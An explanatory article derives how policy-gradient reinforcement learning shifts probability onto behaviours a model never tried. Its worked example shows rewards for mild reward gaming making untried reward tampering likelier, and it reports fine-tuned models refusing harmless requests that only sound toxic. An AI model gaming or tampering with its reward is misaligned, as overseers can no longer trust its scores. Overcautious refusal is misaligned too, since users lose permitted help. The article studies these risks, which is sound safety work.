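# How reinforcement learning changes the probability of behaviours a model has never tried

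## What does policy-gradient training strengthen?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Its early uses were mostly in games and the control of machines. Developers of language models now also use it to make a model's answers suit human raters and to improve its work in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

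A system can score well by exploiting a flaw in its scoring rule instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the extreme case, it can alter the mechanism that computes the reward, which they call reward tampering. Whether training pushes a system towards tampering depends in part on how training affects behaviour the system has never tried. Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from the attempts a system makes, and some researchers infer that training will not strengthen a behaviour the system has never tried. But a neural network uses the same set of numbers, its weights, for all its behaviour, so adjusting them for one behaviour can change others.

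### The update

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a game-playing agent, the situation is the state of the game and the actions are the available moves. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a paper on training language models with rewards, defines the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the prompt or starting position to the end. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations treat a whole response as one action with one reward.

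Policy-gradient methods change the weights after each sampled trajectory, or each batch of them, by the following rule:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, A(\tau) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\tau$ for the sampled trajectory and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability the policy gives to the actions in it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that trajectory more likely. The advantage $A(\tau)$ measures how much better the trajectory scored than a baseline, usually the average score, and the step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number. A positive advantage therefore makes the sampled trajectory more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero does not change the weights.

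Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the policy-gradient rule REINFORCE and proved that its average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. If the step size is the same for every weight, the average update equals the step size times that gradient.

Suppose a program chooses a family's dinner, picking soup with probability 50%, pasta with 30% and curry with 20%. It stores a raw score, called a logit, for each dish, and the softmax function turns the three logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks soup. The family rates the meal 8 out of 10, and the running average rating is 6, so the advantage is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the logit for soup rises by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10, while the logits for pasta and curry fall by 0.06 and 0.04, in proportion to each dish's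 probability. The new probabilities are 53.8% for soup, 27.5% for pasta and 18.7% for curry.

If the family had given the soup a 4, the same calculation would instead have lowered soup to 46.2% and raised pasta to 32.5% and curry to 21.3%, even though nobody cooked curry on either evening. The lecture slides *Policy-gradient methods*, which contain pages from a draft of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describe this rule for logits and note that "the non-selected actions move in the opposite direction." The dishes in this program are linked only by the requirement that their probabilities sum to one.

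The choice of baseline determines which attempts count as successes. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a common method for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If a model answers a mathematics problem four times and only one answer is right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1/3. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Subtracting a baseline greatly reduces the noise in the update. Lambert explains that it does not change the update on average, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one and the subtracted part cancels.

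### Why an unsampled trajectory contributes no term

The quantity that policy-gradient methods aim to raise is expected reward, the sum over all possible trajectories of probability times reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) \, R(\tau)$$

This sum covers every possible attempt, including attempts at tampering. Nobody can compute it for a real system because there are far too many trajectories. A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10<sup>470</sup> forms.

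The way round this is a piece of elementary calculus. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum can be rewritten as an average over trajectories that the policy itself generates:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) \, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \big] \, R(\tau)$$

Each trajectory counts here in proportion to its probability, which is what makes the sum an average.

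The probability of a trajectory also depends on the environment, for example on how a game responds to a move. But the environment does not depend on the weights, so that part of the gradient is zero and only the policy's own probabilities remain. An average is something one can estimate from a sample. The algorithm lets the policy make $N$ attempts, subtracts the baseline from each reward and computes

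$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A(\tau_i) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

A trajectory that is not among the $N$ attempts has no term in the update, so the update would be the same whatever reward that trajectory would have received.

Suppose a model would tamper with its reward once in a billion attempts, and it is trained on a million attempts. The chance that it tampers even once during training is about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of runs, the training data contain no information about how much reward tampering would have received. Even the exact gradient, which involves no sampling, multiplies each trajectory's term by its probability, so a one-in-a-billion act with a reward of 1,000 has a weight of one millionth.

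In the strict form of the method, the attempts must come from the current policy. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy optimization chapter of its teaching material, stresses this difference from ordinary supervised training, where the data stay fixed while the weights change. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used descendant of REINFORCE, relaxes this requirement a little by taking several gradient steps on one batch. Lambert gives one to four as common. After the first step the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, so PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It also clips this ratio, so that once a well-scoring action has become more probable by a set margin, further steps on that batch stop pushing its probability up.

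The ratio and the clip both apply only to actions in the batch, so neither brings in unsampled actions. The clip therefore does not directly limit how far the same steps can move the probability of an action outside the batch.

### Reward as reinforcement

In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued from this mechanism that reward is not what trained agents optimize. On this reinforcement view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but that does not make reward the agent's goal. Turner proposed replacing the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". He later specified that he had in mind methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

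His first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste of the first bite triggers a reward in the brain. The brain's credit assignment, the process that works out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward, then makes those thoughts more likely to recur. The person had been thinking that the evening would be fun, that the shop was close, and that it was time to take out a wallet. None of these thoughts was about reward, so credit assignment doesn't strengthen any thoughts about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen those thoughts, and over many meals the person could come to care about reward for its own sake.

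Turner's second illustration is a robot that a human trains by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen routines for recognizing and grabbing rubbish. Suppose the robot later works out that the button is what updates it. Turner argues that it would still have no motive to seize the button, because past updates built up only decisions about rubbish. The argument matters for untried behaviour because it implies that an agent that training has never reinforced for seeking reward will not start to seek it.

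This seems to contradict theorems guaranteeing that certain reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these guarantees require conditions that real training does not meet, such as trying every action. By the logic of those theorems, a person who could get an enormous reward from drugs on the other side of the world would inevitably travel there. Real people may never try them, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner also responds to the related objection that training selects for whatever earns reward. He points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent scores only when it reaches a goal that is the only red object around, training that favours high scores equally favours going to red objects.

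Turner made an exception for a robot that happens to hit the reward button early in training, because credit assignment will make it hit the button again. He advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. At that stage he expected a capable agent to leave the button alone, because becoming a reward-seeker would interfere with whatever it already cared about. This last argument depends on the agent's foresight, so it could be right or wrong regardless of how updates work.

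Turner drew a stronger inference in the essay's first version, writing that agents that do not think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers. He later replaced this with the weaker claim that a new motive built around reward is one of several possible outcomes, and in 2025 he conceded that language models may already have thoughts about reward from their initial training on text.

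### Two claims that are easy to run together

The argument from sampling joins two statements that have quite different standing.

- **Claim (a):** the algorithm computes its updates only from sampled trajectories.
- **Claim (b):** only sampled behaviours become more probable.

Claim (a) is a fact about the formula. It holds for on-policy methods, which learn from the policy's own current attempts, and the small delay in PPO does not change this. It fails for methods that learn from other material, such as human demonstrations or another agent's stored attempts, though even these methods learn only from recorded behaviour.

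Claim (b) does not follow from (a), because the formula yields a change to the weights, and the weights determine the probability of every behaviour, sampled or not. The dinner program is a weak counterexample to (b). A bad score for soup makes curry more likely, but only because probabilities must sum to one, and a good score for soup makes curry less likely. Language models are a better counterexample. Almost none of a model's possible responses ever occur in training, so if only the exact responses it had sampled became more probable, training on one set of problems could not help it with a new one. Developers train models this way because it does help. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalizes across domains far better than training on example answers does.

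A narrower version of (b), about kinds of behaviour, remains open. Practice on algebra problems may well improve a model's answers to other algebra problems. It is much less obvious that rewarding one kind of act, such as flattering the user, would raise the probability of a kind that never occurred in training, such as editing the file that holds the score. The answer depends on how a particular network uses its weights for both acts, so the formula alone is not enough, and only experiments can show how far the effect reaches.

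A softmax policy gives every response some probability above zero, and an update can raise the small ones. If updates on other behaviour lifted the one-in-a-billion act of tampering to one in ten thousand, a run of 100,000 attempts would produce it about ten times. It would then have its own terms in the update, and if it scored well the algorithm would reinforce it directly. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to accept (b), though some people reason as if it were true. In the discussion under *Models Don't Get Reward*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter likened reinforcement learning to evolution and suggested that the range of models within its reach "only narrows (never widens)" with each step. The commenter made this remark in passing and doubted the biological analogy offered in its support.

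Turner did not commit to (b) in its general form. In his account of the pizza, credit assignment makes the responsible decisions more likely in "similar situations", which extends the effect beyond the situation that produced the reward. He goes further in a footnote, suggesting that an animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general, including ones it has never met. He adds that the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how far an update on one input changes a network's output on another, describes which other behaviours a given update will also strengthen.

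## How can rewarding one behaviour raise the probability of another that was never tried?

For two simple kinds of policy, we can calculate by hand how the weight changes from a policy-gradient update affect the probability of an option the policy did not sample. In the first, each option has its own logit. In the second, the policy computes all its logits from a few shared weights, as a neural network does with many more.

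Both calculations use log-probabilities because small changes in them are easy to interpret. A rise of 0.07 makes an option about 7% more likely, whether its probability started at one in two or one in a million.

### A separate logit for each option

Suppose the policy chooses among options with logits $z_i$ and probabilities $p_i$. It samples option $a$, which turns out to have advantage $A$. With step size $\alpha$, the update changes each logit by

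$$\Delta z_i = \alpha A \, (\mathbb{1}[i=a] - p_i)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for the sampled option and 0 for the others. The expression without the step size is what *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls the regular estimator.

The softmax function divides by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. When the logits change a little, the logarithm of that sum changes by the average of the logit changes, weighted by probability. The log-probability of any option $b$ therefore changes by

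$$\Delta \log p_b \approx \Delta z_b - \sum_i p_i \, \Delta z_i$$

For an option $b$ that the policy did not sample, the first term is $-\alpha A \, p_b$. The weighted average is $\alpha A \, (p_a - \sum_i p_i^2)$. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta \log p_b \approx \alpha A \left( \sum_i p_i^2 - p_a - p_b \right)$$

We can check this with the dinner program, which picked soup (50%) over pasta (30%) and curry (20%), with an advantage of 2 and a step size of 0.1. The squared probabilities sum to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the log-probability of curry changes by 0.2 × (0.38 − 0.5 − 0.2) = −0.064. That lowers curry's probability from 20% to 18.7%, which matches the earlier calculation.

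The sum of squared probabilities measures how concentrated the policy is. It equals 1 if one option has all the probability, and 0.25 if four options share it equally. It never exceeds the probability of the most likely option. So if the policy samples its most likely option and the reward is good, the bracket is negative for every other option, and they all become less likely.

Rewarding an unlikely behaviour can instead raise the probability of one that was never sampled. Take a policy that does honest work with probability 0.9, games the scoring mildly with probability 0.1 and tampers with the reward with probability one in a million. Suppose it samples mild gaming and earns a good score. The squared probabilities sum to 0.82, and subtracting gaming's probability of 0.1 makes the bracket 0.72. Because this is positive, tampering becomes more likely.

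This happens even though the logit for tampering falls very slightly. The logit for honest work falls much more, and the lost probability goes to all the other options. Any other unsampled act with a probability of one in a million, however harmless, would gain by the same percentage, because this spread does not depend on what the act is.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, resembles RLOO but subtracts the average reward of the whole group of responses and then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The advantages in a group therefore sum to zero. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each response has its own logit, this leaves the logits of all unsampled responses unchanged.

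The probability of an unsampled behaviour can change even when its logit does not. Suppose a group of eight contains seven honest attempts and one mild gaming attempt, and only the gaming attempt scores. Its advantage is 2.65, and the seven honest attempts have −0.38 each, or −2.65 together. With a step size of 0.01, the log-probability of tampering, which was not sampled, changes by −0.01 × (0.1 × 2.65 − 0.9 × 2.65), or about +0.021. This makes tampering about 2% more likely. If the seven honest attempts had scored and the gaming attempt had not, tampering would have become about 2% less likely.

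### Logits computed from shared features

Real policies do not store a number for each possible response. A simple step towards them is to describe each option $i$ by a list of features $\phi_i$, such as how much gaming it involves and how much honest work. The policy has one weight for each feature, and the logit is

$$z_i = \theta \cdot \phi_i + c_i$$

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The fixed offset $c_i$ makes some options rarer than others from the start.

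For such a policy, the gradient of the log-probability of an option is its features minus the policy's mean features, as *Policy-gradient methods* also notes. The mean features are $\bar\phi = \sum_i p_i \phi_i$, the average over all options weighted by probability. After sampling option $a$ with advantage $A$, the update to the weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha A \, (\phi_a - \bar\phi)$$

The log-probability of option $b$ then changes by the product of this update with the gradient for $b$:

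$$\Delta \log p_b \approx \alpha A \, (\phi_b - \bar\phi) \cdot (\phi_a - \bar\phi)$$

The probability of option $b$ can rise steeply even if the model has never tried it, provided its features differ from the policy's average in the same direction as those of the sampled option. A feature that every option shares to the same degree cancels out when the average is subtracted, so it doesn't contribute to this rise.

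Separate logits are a special case of the formula. If each option has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all others, the product is $\sum_i p_i^2 - p_a - p_b$, the same as before.

If $b$ is the sampled option itself, the product is a squared length, which is never negative. A rewarded option therefore always becomes more likely, at least for small steps. Whether another option gains on it depends on the difference between the two:

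$$\Delta \log \frac{p_b}{p_a} \approx \alpha A \, (\phi_b - \phi_a) \cdot (\phi_a - \bar\phi)$$

When the advantage is positive, the probability of an untried behaviour $b$ grows faster than that of the rewarded behaviour $a$ only if $b$ lies further than $a$ in the direction in which $a$ differs from the average. This means $b$ must have what distinguishes $a$ from the average, and have it more strongly.

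Shared features can also keep training from settling on the best action. In *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) studied policies with two features and four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. They assumed that the algorithm knows all four rewards, so missing samples could not cause a failure. With one assignment of features, training reached the best action from every starting point. When they swapped the features of the second and third actions but kept the rewards the same, training from some starting points never settled on the best action. The path in their illustration got stuck at the action worth 8. They proved that training succeeds with a suitable step size if some weighting of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards.

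### The general form

The same reasoning applies to any network whose output changes smoothly with its weights. To first order, the change in a log-probability is its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. If the policy samples response $a$ in situation $s$, the log-probability of response $b$ in situation $s'$ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(b \mid s') \approx \alpha \, A \, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(b \mid s'), \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) \big\rangle$$

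As before, the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, now over all the network's weights. The effect of a batch is the average of the effects of its samples.

The step size and the advantage of the sampled response have the same roles as in the basic update. The inner product (the term in angle brackets) measures how much the weight changes that favour $a$ in $s$ also favour $b$ in $s'$. It is positive if those changes favour $b$, negative if they work against it and zero if they do neither.

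Yu and colleagues point out that shared weights change the probability of an unsampled response only through the alignment of its gradient with the gradients of sampled responses. The unsampled response's own reward plays no part, so this effect can raise the probability of a behaviour that would score badly as easily as one that would score well.

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the inner product the response-level neural tangent kernel and uses it to argue that practice on one mathematics question improves the answers to similar ones. The argument assumes that the gradients of correct answers align with each other, that the gradients of wrong answers do too, and that the two groups are unrelated. Under these assumptions, rewarding correct answers to one question raises the probability of correct answers to the other, and penalizing wrong answers lowers the probability of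 wrong ones. The assumptions are plausible for similar questions, but the paper justifies them with a general argument about very wide networks and does not measure the gradients.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the inner product, and so the effect of one training step, into three factors. The first is the push on the logits at the training input, which raises the target's logit and lowers those of the alternatives. The second is the kernel, a table of numbers that gives how far a change in each logit at that input carries over to each logit at another input. The third converts the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their weighted average, as in the softmax calculation above. In the two simple policies, the kernel entry for options $i$ and $j$ is $\phi_i \cdot \phi_j$. With separate logits, this is 1 when $i = j$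 and 0 otherwise.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that learns to recognize handwritten digits. A training step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability the network gives to "4" on other pictures of a 4, and also on pictures of a 9 that look similar. Over many steps these effects add up, and the network tends to confuse the two digits.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the corresponding formula for language models trained with rewards. The effect is a sum over all the tokens of all the sampled responses, each weighted by the reward of its response. Tomihari also divides the kernel into two parts. One compares the network's internal features for the two contexts, as in the simple policy. The other accounts for changes in the features themselves, since training also alters the layers that compute them.

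If the features of any two contexts have an inner product of zero or more, then through the part that compares features, rewarding a token in one context raises that token more than any other in every other context, except those with unrelated features. This spread takes little account of meaning. Tomihari argues that useful learning has to come mostly from the other part, which can distinguish between contexts.

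Language models can show this effect. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic requests paired with refusals. This was supervised fine-tuning, which imitates examples and uses no reward, but its weight updates also affect other behaviours, as they do in reinforcement learning. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of toxic requests. The models also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that only sounded toxic, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), although no training example had taught them to refuse these.

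Lu and colleagues measured a high kernel similarity between the two kinds of request. They then trained the models to represent the two kinds differently before teaching them to refuse, and unnecessary refusals fell. This supports the kernel explanation better than the similarity alone, because they changed the supposed cause and saw the effect change. However, one of the five tests of unnecessary refusal draws on the same collection of prompts they used to separate the two kinds.

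### A worked example

The three options from before can now be followed through a whole training run. The features are (gaming, honesty).

- Honest work has features (0, 1) and starts at probability 0.9.
- Mild gaming has features (1, 0) and starts at 0.1.
- Tampering starts at one in a million. Its features are (0.8, 0) in one version of the example and (2, 0) in another.

Both weights start at zero, so the fixed offsets alone set the starting probabilities. Only mild gaming earns a reward, and training continues until the policy chooses it with probability 0.99. The policy never samples tampering. For comparison, a third version gives each option a separate logit.

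Before the first update, the policy's mean features are (0.1, 0.9), since tampering is too rare to matter. Subtracting this mean from the features of mild gaming gives (0.9, −0.9). If the step size times the advantage is 0.1, the update adds 0.09 to the gaming weight and subtracts 0.09 from the honesty weight.

If tampering has features (2, 0), it differs from the mean by (1.9, −0.9). The product is 1.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.52, so its log-probability rises by 0.252. With features (0.8, 0), the product is 1.44 and the rise is 0.144. With separate logits, the rise is 0.072, from the 0.72 calculated earlier. Mild gaming has a product of 1.62, so its log-probability rises by 0.162. Of these three versions, tampering therefore grows faster than gaming in the first step only when its features are (2, 0).

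**The whole run.** Each later update also adds to the gaming weight and subtracts almost the same amount from the honesty weight. Call the total $x$. The logit of mild gaming has then risen by $x$ and that of honest work has fallen by $x$, so the ratio of gaming to honest work has grown by a factor of $e^{2x}$. That ratio goes from 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, to 0.99/0.01, or 99. This is a factor of 891, so

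$$e^{x} = \sqrt{891} \approx 29.85, \qquad x \approx 3.40$$

The ratio of tampering to gaming starts at 0.000001/0.1, or $10^{-5}$. How it changes depends on how much the logit of tampering has risen.

- With separate logits, the logit of tampering hardly moves while that of gaming rises by 3.40. The ratio falls by a factor of 29.85, to $3.35 \times 10^{-7}$. Multiplying by 0.99 gives a final probability of $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$.
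- With features (0.8, 0), the logit of tampering rises by 0.8 × 3.40 = 2.72. This is 0.68 less than the rise for gaming, so the ratio falls by a factor of $e^{0.68} \approx 1.97$. The final probability is $5.0 \times 10^{-6}$.
- With features (2, 0), the logit of tampering rises by 6.79, which is 3.40 more than for gaming. The ratio grows by a factor of 29.85, and the final probability is about $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

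The number of updates does not affect these results, because the calculation uses only the starting and ending probabilities of gaming. The table gives the probability of tampering, in millionths, at four points in the run.

| Probability of mild gaming | Separate logits | Features (0.8, 0) | Features (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 81 |
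| 0.99 | 0.33 | 5.0 | 300 |

With separate logits, tampering rises until gaming reaches 50% and then declines. Early on, it gains probability as honest work loses it. Once gaming is the most likely option, every further reward for gaming takes probability from all the others. The version with features (0.8, 0) follows the same pattern but peaks when gaming is at 90%. Measuring tampering only at the end would miss this peak, though it is small here.

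By the same arithmetic, tampering ends the run more likely than it began if its first feature is above about 0.33. If that feature is above 1, tampering also becomes more likely relative to mild gaming. If it is negative, tampering becomes rarer than it would with separate logits. At −1, for example, the probability of tampering ends near one in 90 million.

In this example, spread alone cannot make tampering more common than gaming, even with features (2, 0), because rewards for gaming keep raising gaming's own probability and leave at most 1% for everything else. Tampering only becomes common enough for the policy to try it.

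### From rare to sampled

If an act has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$. The table below applies this to 100,000 further attempts, with $p$ held fixed.

| Version | Probability of tampering | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 10% |
| Separate logits | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.03 | 3% |
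| Features (0.8, 0) | $5.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.5 | 39% |
| Features (2, 0) | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 30 | nearly 100% |

In the last version the policy samples tampering, so the reward for tampering begins to matter. Suppose the reward is 10 for tampering and 1 for mild gaming, the baseline is the current average reward, and the step size is 0.1. The first sampled case of tampering then has an advantage of about 9, and the update makes tampering about two and a half times as likely. After roughly ten such cases tampering is as common as gaming, and ordinary reinforcement makes it more common still. Training on gaming only made tampering likely enough to be sampled, and the policy learned from those samples that tampering is rewarded.

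If tampering earned no reward, each sampled case would have a negative advantage, and the update would make tampering rarer. A detector that catches tampering when it appears could therefore correct the spread, provided the cases it misses do not earn enough reward to outweigh the ones it catches.

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) found that when a model can solve a problem in several correct ways, GRPO favours whichever way is already common. The common solution appears more often in the samples, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes still more common. Once the probability of another solution falls well below one over the number of attempts in a group, they write, it "cannot recover under on-policy sampling". As they predicted, a toy policy that chose among a finite list of outputs, three of them correct, ended up concentrated on the correct output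 that had been most likely at the start.

The derivation fits a model with a separate logit for each solution. In it, unsampled solutions lose probability through the softmax function, and the formula for how two solutions diverge is the one separate logits give. This leaves out the possibility that a sampled solution raises the probability of an unsampled one through shared features. The derivation also applies to only a single group of attempts. In a group of eight, an act with probability $3 \times 10^{-4}$ has only a 0.24% chance of appearing, well below the paper's threshold. But 100,000 attempts make 12,500 such groups, and the act appears in about 30 of them.

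Their conclusion has support from real models. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and measured how often at least one of its attempts at a problem was right. The trained model beat the original when each had one attempt per problem, but did worse on two benchmarks when each had 256. This suggests that training made some rare correct solutions even rarer. Alternative solutions to the same problem compete directly for probability, so spread may help least in this case. Still, the result shows that we can't assume rare behaviour becomes more likely under training just because weights are shared.

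### What penalties do to untried behaviour

A negative advantage reverses the sign of every change above. With separate logits, penalising the most likely option raises the probability of every other option, just as a bad score for soup raised the probability of curry. In the example, penalising honest work with step size times advantage equal to −0.1 raises the log-probability of tampering by 0.008 with separate logits, 0.016 with features (0.8, 0) and 0.028 with features (2, 0).

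These changes are small, but honest attempts are nine times as frequent as gaming attempts. Nine such penalties raise tampering by 0.252 in the last version, as much as one reward of the same size for gaming. A policy could therefore drift towards tampering without any reward for gaming if its honest attempts keep scoring below the baseline, which might happen when a task is too hard for it to do honestly.

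*e3* (2025), a paper on exploration in language models, proves a related result for GRPO. If the policy samples a very likely wrong answer when all other answers are very unlikely, the penalty makes the distribution more even by moving probability to answers the policy rarely produces. This is useful for training because one of those answers may be right.

Yu and colleagues tested whether heavier penalties help exploration. They divided the advantages of correct responses by ten, so penalties dominated. The policy stayed more varied, and with many attempts per problem it did better than under standard GRPO. With 256 attempts it matched the original model. However, the stronger penalties could make training unstable, because wrong answers the model was confident in sometimes displaced correct ones.

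Penalizing an unlikely option has the opposite effect. In the example, an equally strong penalty on mild gaming lowers tampering by 0.072 with separate logits and by 0.252 with features (2, 0), while honest work gains. Ren and Sutherland call the separate-logit part the squeezing effect. Most of the probability taken from an unlikely option goes to the option that was already most likely, and other unlikely options lose too. The effect is stronger when the penalized option was less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in a simple classifier.

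Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing limits exploration when language models train with GRPO. They give a proof for the softmax function, but their evidence from training is less direct. The share of competition problems that a model solved in at least one of 128 attempts did not rise steadily during training, which could have other causes. Ren and Sutherland also point out that when a policy learns from its own samples, training mostly penalizes responses it is fairly likely to give, so squeezing should be weaker than when it trains on responses that someone else wrote.

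Penalizing mild gaming makes untried tampering less likely if the two share features, and usually slightly less likely even if they do not. Penalizing honest work that fails makes untried tampering more likely.

### Where the calculation stops holding

The formulas for a single update are exact only for very small steps. In the first update of the example, the separate-logit formula gives a rise of 0.072 for tampering, while an exact calculation gives 0.0705. This error grows roughly with the square of the step size. Tomihari considers it negligible in language-model training, because developers use small learning rates and limit the size of the gradient. The approximation does not affect the final probabilities in the example, which follow from the total movement of the weights.

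This reasoning assumes that the features stay fixed. In a real network, training also changes the features, so mild gaming and tampering could become more or less alike during a run. Ren and Sutherland's analysis assumes that one example's influence on others stays relatively stable, and they report checking this for a small image classifier and for language models. The assumption may not hold through a long run of reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behaviour much more.

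The example also has a single situation and treats each behaviour as one choice. A real act of tampering may take many steps, such as finding the file that holds the score, opening it and changing the number. The probability of the whole act is the product of the probabilities of these steps. An update could make some steps more likely and others less likely, and the log-probability of the whole act changes by the sum of the changes in the steps' log-probabilities.

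Many training methods penalise moving away from the starting model, but the example leaves this penalty out. Tomihari's formula includes it in a common form, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each change in a behaviour's probability by how often the trained policy produces that behaviour. The penalty would limit the rise in gaming, and so the spread to tampering, but it would have little direct effect on tampering. In the version with features (2, 0), tampering becomes 300 times as likely but adds only about 0.002 to the divergence, while gaming adds about 2.3.

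Finally, the features in the example are invented. The final probability of tampering ranges from $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, a factor of about 900, depending only on how much of the rewarded feature tampering has. In a language model nobody chooses that amount, and researchers have to estimate it from the model's gradients or internal features.

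## What makes two responses close to each other inside a language model?

Researchers measure how close two responses are in a real language model by computing the kernel, which is the inner product of the responses' gradients. This single number does not show why the responses are close, but splitting the calculation by token and by layer helps explain it.

### The two parts of the kernel

A language model writes one token at a time, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The inner product for two responses is therefore a sum over all pairs made of one token from each. Two responses of 100 tokens have 10,000 pairs. Each token in a pair has a context, which is the prompt plus the text before that token.

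At each context $c$, the network computes a list of a few thousand features, $\phi(c)$. Its last layer, the classifier, has a row of weights $W_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the logit of that token is $W_v \cdot \phi(c)$. Tomihari writes the change in the log-probabilities at context $c$ after one training step as

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid c) \approx \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{l} r_i \; T_c \, K(c, c_{i,l}) \, d_{i,l} \Big]$$

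Here $N$ is the number of prompts, and the expectation is the average over the policy's responses to prompt $i$. The index $l$ runs over the tokens of a response, and $r_i$ is the response's reward after any KL penalty.

The remaining terms are the three factors that Ren and Sutherland separate. From right to left, they are the push $d_{i,l}$ on the logits at the training context, the kernel $K$ that carries that push over to context $c$, and $T_c$, which subtracts the weighted average.

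The kernel is the sum of two parts:

$$K(c, c') = \langle \phi(c), \phi(c') \rangle \, I \; + \; W J(c) \, J(c')^\top W^\top$$

The first term, the representation part, comes from training the classifier. $I$ is the identity matrix, so this part carries a push on a token only to the same token in other contexts, with a strength that depends on how similar the features of the two contexts are. The second term, the gradient part, comes from training all the layers below the classifier. $J(c)$ holds the derivatives of the features at $c$ with respect to the weights of those layers. Because this part passes through $W$, it can carry a push on one token to a different token.

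### The representation part spreads tokens, not meanings

Suppose the policy samples the token "Sure" in a context where it had a probability of 0.2. If the step size times the reward is 0.1 and all feature vectors have length 1, the logit of "Sure" in that context rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. In another context, it rises by 0.08 times the cosine of the angle between the two contexts' feature vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.6, the logit rises by 0.048, and with a cosine of 0.04, it rises by about 0.003.

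Every other token's logit falls a little, so "Sure" gains the most in both contexts. Tomihari derives this kind of spread, largely regardless of meaning, assuming that no two contexts have features with a negative inner product.

The assumption looks reasonable for the models that researchers have checked. Tomihari computed the features of 500 prompts after supervised fine-tuning. The mean cosine between the features of different prompts was 0.606 for Pythia-2.8B (minimum 0.247, standard deviation 0.085) and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B (minimum 0.042, standard deviation 0.324). These figures cover only the ends of prompts, not contexts in the middle of a response. However, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, compared the features of different responses in a standard dataset and found that over 99% of the inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B.

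This limits how much the representation part can change the probability of a behaviour the model has never tried. It does not raise the logits of a tampering command's tokens if those tokens never occurred in a rewarded response, however similar the contexts are. Any of the tokens that did occur in rewarded responses get higher logits in nearly every context, including contexts where they serve a different purpose.

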